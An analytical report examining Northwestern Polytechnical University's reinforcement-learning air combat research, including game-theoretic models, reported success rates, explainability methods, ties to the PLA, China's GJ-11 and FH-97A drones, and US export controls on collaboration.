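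### Combat as a zero-sum game

Game theory explicitly models an opponent who responds. In this abstract zero-sum game, two players choose at the same time. Each number is the amount the row player gains and the column player loses.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −2 | 2 |

The row player does better by being unpredictable than by always picking the same row. A player who always picks row 1 will lose 1 each time once the opponent notices and switches to column 2. Always picking row 2 is worse, because the opponent can choose column 1 and win 2.

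Let p be the probability of playing row 1. The row player's average gain is

- against column 1: 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2
- against column 2: −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p

The opponent will choose whichever average is lower. The lower average is highest when the two are equal, so 5p − 2 = 2 − 3p, which gives p = 1/2. Both averages are then 0.5.

The column player can do the same calculation. If q is the probability of playing column 1, row 1 earns 4q − 1 on average and row 2 earns 2 − 4q. These are equal when q = 3/8, where both rows again earn 0.5. Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and 0.5 is the value of the game.

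A row player who chooses between the two rows with equal probability is guaranteed an average of at least 0.5 against any opponent, even one who knows the probabilities, provided the opponent does not know the actual choice in advance. The guarantee applies only to the average, so the row player may still lose 2 in a single round. The row player also gives up the chance to exploit mistakes. Against someone who always plays column 1, mixing still averages 0.5, while row 1 would earn 3 every time.

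Real combat breaks several of the assumptions. A pilot who is shot down has no later rounds to average over. The two sides' interests may not be exactly opposed, since both might prefer withdrawing to losing an aircraft each. They also choose continuously from far more than two options, often without knowing where the other aircraft is.

Nobody knows the payoffs exactly, and an error in one can lead a player to choose a losing strategy. Suppose the 3 in the table should have been 1. The half-and-half strategy then averages (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 against column 1, so a player who expected to gain at least 0.5 on average can lose 0.5. The correct strategy for the altered game plays row 1 two-thirds of the time and breaks even on average. A simulator that overestimates a missile's effectiveness could cause this kind of error.

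### Games with incomplete information

*Air Combat Strategies Generation of CGF Based on MADDPG and Reward Shaping* (2020), which appears on NPU's research portal, models combat as a zero-sum Markov game, in which each pair of choices has a payoff and also leads to a new situation with new choices. Unlike a single payoff table, such a game can describe a fight that unfolds over time.

Zhang Dong's group at NPU added uncertainty about the opponent. In *Cooperative maneuver decision making for multi-UAV air combat* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates probabilities as new observations arrive, estimates what the opponent is trying to do. Suppose the program initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an enemy intends to attack. Attackers turn towards their target 80% of the time, and other aircraft do so 20% of the time. If the enemy turns towards the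 drone, the chance that it is attacking rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

The researchers then used multi-agent reinforcement learning to look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best response given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow from what it has seen. The simulated drones cooperated effectively.

Ren and colleagues say their learning method obtains this equilibrium, but good simulated performance is not enough to support that claim. The algorithm they used, a multi-agent version of deep deterministic policy gradient, has no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. One could test the claim directly by freezing the drones' strategy and training a new opponent solely to beat it. If the new opponent does better than it could against an equilibrium strategy, the method has not found the equilibrium.

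### What Fu and Yang's 88% measures

Fu and Yang, both at NPU, reported an 88% success rate in March 2026 for a program that predicts the enemy's movements and switches between three expert programs. The drone in their simulation was an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, although the paper's title refers to air combat. The drone succeeded if it got within one kilometre of a target in a ten-by-ten-kilometre area patrolled by five hostile drones.

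The task was favourable in other ways. The drone flew at 25 metres per second and its opponents at 15, so it could outrun them. It could detect them at 2 kilometres, while they could detect it at only 1.5. All the aircraft moved in two dimensions.

The navigation expert steers the drone toward the target and ignores threats. The stealth expert uses the predicted movements to keep the drone out of detection range, and the breakthrough expert tries to help it escape once enemies have found it. At each step, every expert calculates an *advantage* for each possible action, meaning how much better the action is than the expert's usual choice in that situation. The drone then takes the action with the highest advantage. During training, the navigation expert was in control most often and the breakthrough expert least often.

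This way of switching may be flawed because the experts learned from different rewards, so their advantages are not necessarily on the same scale. The breakthrough expert, which trained with a heavy penalty for being exposed, might take control simply because its advantages are numerically larger.

Fu and Yang ran each method 50 times:

| Method | Success rate | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deep Q-network method | 64% | 1.56 |
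| Particle swarm optimisation | 69% | 1.87 |
| Game theory | 77% | 1.41 |
| Three experts, no prediction | 80% | 1.15 |
| Three experts with prediction | 88% | 0.24 |

The drone succeeded in 44 of 50 runs (88%) with prediction and 40 without it, which is weak evidence that prediction made it more likely to reach its target. Exposure fell by much more, so prediction probably did help the drone stay hidden. There are some problems with the figures, though. Neither 69% nor 77% of 50 is a whole number, and Fu and Yang describe exposure as a count in one place and as a time in seconds in another. They also report a prediction accuracy of 80.2% without saying how close a predicted position has to be to count as correct.

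### The explainable system and the "black box" claim

In May 2024, news reports credited Zhang Dong's group with solving a different problem, how to understand why a neural network acts as it does. In the South China Morning Post article *Breaking the black box*, Stephen Chen wrote that "China has overcome a hurdle that has baffled militaries for years" and that the system could explain its decisions and the motives behind them to humans.

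In *Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning* (2024), Yang Shuheng, Zhang Dong and colleagues built a model that recognises the intention behind a drone's manoeuvres. They calculated the importance of each decision and the probability of each intention, then used the results to revise the rewards and the training. They tested the method in simulation. Inquirer Tech's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* (2024) describes these steps fairly accurately and adds that an experienced pilot could use the explanations to find the program's errors.

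This is useful for debugging. If the model indicates that a drone was probably retreating when it should have been attacking, the designer knows which part of training to examine. But a second model produces this explanation by interpreting the drone's behaviour, and the explanation can be plausible but wrong. The neural network that chose the manoeuvre remains just as hard to interpret.

Zhang Dong's group wrote in *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) that the "black-box nature" of deep reinforcement learning still makes its strategies difficult to interpret and trust. In *Hierarchical Intent-Driven Air Combat Decision Making with Bidirectional Temporal Modeling*, other NPU researchers (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also listed poor interpretability among the common faults of existing methods.

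The 2025 study by Zhang's group is meant to help a pilot understand the drones flying alongside. It first finds the key decisions in a flight path, then uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to estimate how much each piece of information contributed to them. Suppose a decision scores 0 with no information, 4 with only the enemy's distance, 2 with only the angle, and 10 with both. Distance adds 4 if it is included first and 10 − 2 = 8 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The value for angle is 4, and the two values add up to the full 10.

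Xiong and colleagues tested these explanations by removing information from the program's inputs and running the simulation again. They also rebuilt the inputs based on the explanations and found that the drone performed as well as before. This is better evidence than plausibility alone, because a wrong explanation could fail the test. It doesn't show that the explanations help pilots. Researchers could test that by checking whether pilots who see the explanations predict the drone's next move more accurately than pilots who don't.

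## Links to the Chinese military and the view from outside China

The PLA uses the term "intelligentised warfare" for war in which AI is central to weapons and command. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that war was moving towards an "informationized" form, built on networks and data, and that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". The US Defense Department, in its annual reports on the Chinese military, defines the idea as the expanded use of AI and other advanced technologies at every level of war, a definition broad enough to include both supply planning and drones that choose their own manoeuvres.

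Chinese state media coverage of air combat places the most emphasis on manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed aircraft and drones operate as one formation. According to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV expects drones to take over dangerous attacks on ground targets, sparing crews and costly aircraft. CCTV describes the GJ-11 stealth drone as a future "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies and supports a crewed fighter.

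This vision keeps a person in or near the fight. NPU's research on drone formations and on explaining a drone's decisions to a pilot flying alongside fits it better than the university's one-against-one programs, which make every decision without a human.

### How strong the links to the PLA are

NPU's connections to the PLA are easy to find, but most provide little evidence of whether the PLA uses the university's air combat software.

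| Kind of link | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shared doctrine | The 2021 survey by AVIC, NPU and Harbin researchers presents AI as the next stage of fighter development | The researchers know what the military wants |
| Funding | The Aeronautical Science Foundation helped pay for Li Yongfeng's 2023 study | The aviation sector considers the subject useful |
| Joint laboratory | NPU built its national drone laboratory with a Chengdu aircraft design institute and the PLA's Air Force Engineering University | The institutions have a lasting relationship |
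| Co-author in an AVIC institute | Xie Feng, of AVIC's Chengdu design institute, worked on the 2026 study of drone formations | Aircraft designers take part in the research |
| Co-author in the PLA | Shan Shengzhe, of PLA Unit 93995, worked on the 2025 dogfighting study | Someone in the PLA takes part in the research |
| Adoption in service | No public example | |

Shared doctrine is the weakest evidence of a link to the Chinese military, because a researcher can borrow official language simply to make a project sound important. The survey's sequence of mechanisation, information technology and then AI closely follows the PLA's own account of how war develops.

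Funding is stronger evidence of a military link if it comes from a body with a military purpose. Li Yongfeng's group also had money from general science foundations, which support much research with no military use. A PLA contract for air combat software would be much better evidence, because it would show that the military wanted a product. The PLA publishes some of its tenders but not the secret ones, so even a thorough search that found no such contract would prove little.

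A joint laboratory lasts longer than a single grant, but it can house dozens of unrelated projects. Co-authorship is more specific because it links a person to a particular study. Xie Feng, Li Ni, Lian Yunxiao and Zhou Pan all worked on both the formation study and the 2025 survey of deep reinforcement learning by Li and colleagues. Publishing together twice probably means they have a continuing project, though Xie could also be an AVIC engineer studying for a degree at NPU.

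The most direct link to the PLA in the dogfighting studies is Shan Shengzhe of PLA Unit 93995, an author of *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning*. The PLA uses five-digit unit numbers partly to conceal what its units do, so it is unclear from the number whether Shan works with pilots, simulators or something else. The unit may have supplied tactics or people for the simulated fights, or it may have contributed only Shan's time. The paper also lists the National Key Laboratory of Aircraft Configuration Design, which suggests that aircraft designers were interested in the research.

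The closest public example of adoption is an AI opponent in an air force simulator. Citing the military newspaper PLA Daily, Tate reports in *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training* that Fang Guoyu, an experienced pilot in a brigade under the PLA's Central Theatre Command, fought it and won at first. Yang, Shan and Zhang also suggest using their own program to train pilots. The resemblance does not show that the brigade's system came from NPU, but it makes training a plausible first use for this kind of software. Mistakes are also less serious in a simulator, where they waste a lesson, than in a drone, which may crash.

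### What outside analysts have studied

An April 2025 study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force research centre, listed NPU among the prominent Chinese institutions researching drone swarms and manned-unmanned teaming. It found no public evidence that the prototypes were fully operational. That finding carries some weight because an air force institute has good reason to look hard for a working Chinese system, although the PLA would also have good reason to hide one.

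For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read 59 Chinese-language journal articles on the obstacles to military AI. The Chinese experts who wrote them worried about poor military data, vulnerable communications networks and inadequate testing, among other things. Experts writing for one another are less likely to boast than officials addressing foreigners, but they may still exaggerate a problem to win money for solving it, and they can't discuss secret programmes. In their 2025 review, researchers from NPU and the Chinese Flight Test Establishment reached a similar conclusion about testing.

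The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, puts NPU in the "very high risk" category of its *China Defence Universities Tracker*. It bases the rating on public information about matters such as defence laboratories, security credentials and military research. The rating can help a foreign university decide how carefully to check a proposed partnership, but it covers NPU as a whole and doesn't show whether a particular researcher works on air combat or corrosion.

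None of these analysts set out to judge NPU's air combat papers, and no outside study devoted to them appears to exist. But engineers abroad read Chinese work on the subject. Dantas and colleagues in Brazil, for example, cited Piao Haiyin's 2020 paper. A 2024 survey of air combat modelling by Norwegian defence researchers and the 2024 Swedish paper introducing the open simulator BVR Gym also cite Chinese papers as ordinary research.

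Readers who want to know which algorithm to try next have little reason to ask who employs the authors. Security analysts trace the employers but rarely examine the experiments. As a result, people can cite a reported win rate in the debate about Chinese air power without anyone outside China having checked the experiment behind it.

### The GJ-11 and FH-97A

The April 2025 finding about prototypes needs updating. In November 2025, the Chinese air force released a film that, according to Global Times, revealed the GJ-11 had entered service. The drone flew in formation with a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D, which jams enemy radar and communications. CCTV said the air force had begun a new kind of cooperation between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

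The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025) noted that the aircraft in the film only flew in formation and did not perform any complex teamwork. It was unclear whether the drone flew itself until the J-20's pilot took over, or whether someone on the ground controlled it. The J-20 had only one seat, although observers had expected two-seat fighters to lead drones. A pilot flying alone has little attention to spare for steering a second aircraft, so if the J-20's pilot was in charge, the GJ-11 must have handled much of its own flying. If ground operators were in charge, the film provides almost no evidence of autonomy.

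State media released more footage on 9 November 2026, two days before the air force's anniversary. Beijing used it to publicise the GJ-11 drone's first live-fire strike and its teaming with J-16 and J-20 fighters, as Newdick reported in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (2026). Two operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, hit the target with the first round after completing their conversion training in five months.

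The accompanying description sounds more like remote piloting than autonomous combat. Operators sit in a cabin and control the entire flight, sending instructions that manage the aircraft's orientation. A training session usually lasts more than six hours. A transport aircraft can carry the whole cabin to the front. The aircraft may still be highly automated, since an operator can order a turn and leave the flight computer to carry it out. But the strike is evidence about the operators, the weapon and the radio link, not about software that chooses tactics.

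The GJ-11 also has a different role from the aircraft in NPU's dogfighting papers. It carries air-to-surface weapons for attacking ground targets and air defences, and its tailless flying-wing shape favours stealth and endurance over hard turns. In *Our Best Look Yet at China's GJ-11 UCAV* (2026), Satam judged it a relatively high-end stealth aircraft rather than a cheap, expendable one, which is another reason not to send it into a close fight.

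The FH-97A's purpose is closer to that of the research, but the drone is further from entering service. Its maker, Feihong, part of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, showed a model at the 2022 Zhuhai airshow and presented it as better suited to air-to-air combat than the earlier FH-97. On 4 December 2026, CGTN's *Advanced FH-97A UAV to debut at upcoming Airshow China* (2026) announced the drone's public debut at that year's show. According to Newdick's *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (2026), the full-size aircraft shown at Zhuhai looked very different from the 2022 model and more like the original FH-97. Photographs show it taking off from a runway, so it has at least reached flight testing.

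Feihong says the FH-97A can find a target and attack it by itself once a human operator has authorised the attack. The company made this claim at an arms fair, where manufacturers have an obvious incentive to exaggerate. Even if the claim is accurate, a drone could do this by flying a planned route, recognising a radar signal and releasing a missile, without having to outmanoeuvre a pilot. Newdick suggests the drone could fly ahead of crewed fighters to extend the reach of their sensors and create chances to attack, a role well suited to that level of skill. Some photographs show the aircraft with air force markings. If they are authentic, the air force may be evaluating the drone, though that would not mean it has ordered any.

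China also displayed what Global Times called "air superiority drones" for the first time at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. These aircraft are the most likely to need the kind of decisions that NPU's programs are trained to make. Observers could see the airframes at the parade but could not learn anything about their software.

By late 2026, China had one combat drone that its state media described as in service and another in flight tests. None of the reports credits either drone's software to NPU. The timing does not establish a connection, because several Chinese institutions study the same problem, including the PLA's Air Force Engineering University and the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center.

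### Export restrictions and the dispute over collaboration

NPU has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since 2001. Exporters need a licence to send specified American goods, software or technology to the foreign organisations on the list. This requirement can also apply to shipments from third countries, if the item falls under American export rules.

The best-known US enforcement case involving NPU concerned hydrophones, or underwater microphones, rather than aircraft. In 2021, Shuren Qin, a Chinese businessman living in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to illegally exporting them to the university. Navies can use hydrophones to detect submarines, but the same instruments can record whales. The case shows why the Commerce Department looks at the recipient as well as the product.

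A separate restriction, a presidential proclamation of May 2020, bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian institutions help to develop military technology. The US government has not published a full list of those organisations, so an applicant from NPU cannot look up whether the rule applies.

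Neither measure bans Americans from reading or citing NPU's papers. American export rules generally don't cover published information or fundamental research that scientists intend to publish and share without restriction. Much joint research with NPU may therefore be legal but unwise.

Those who favour limits on collaboration can point out that a published paper contains only part of what its authors know. Collaborators also learn which experiments failed, how to make a simulator stable and how a good research group works. Such knowledge can easily reach the PLA through NPU's laboratories and co-authors. A foreign partner who joins a civilian project on drone navigation cannot control where its members work next.

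The main argument against limits on collaboration with NPU is that much of the knowledge is already public. Anyone can get the standard learning algorithms, the F-16's aerodynamic data and Sun Haocheng's simulator, so refusing to write a paper with an NPU researcher would not keep NPU from using them. Reinforcement learning for flight control also has civilian uses, such as keeping a delivery drone stable in gusts. Less contact would also leave foreign researchers knowing less about what NPU can do.

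The argument from openness is convincing for general algorithms but much less so for practical engineering. Researchers at NPU already have access to the main learning methods, but they seem to lack evidence that a trained program works on a real aircraft. Joint work on flight testing, sensor data or simulator validation could therefore help the PLA more than another joint paper on deep Q-networks, even if the aircraft were civilian.
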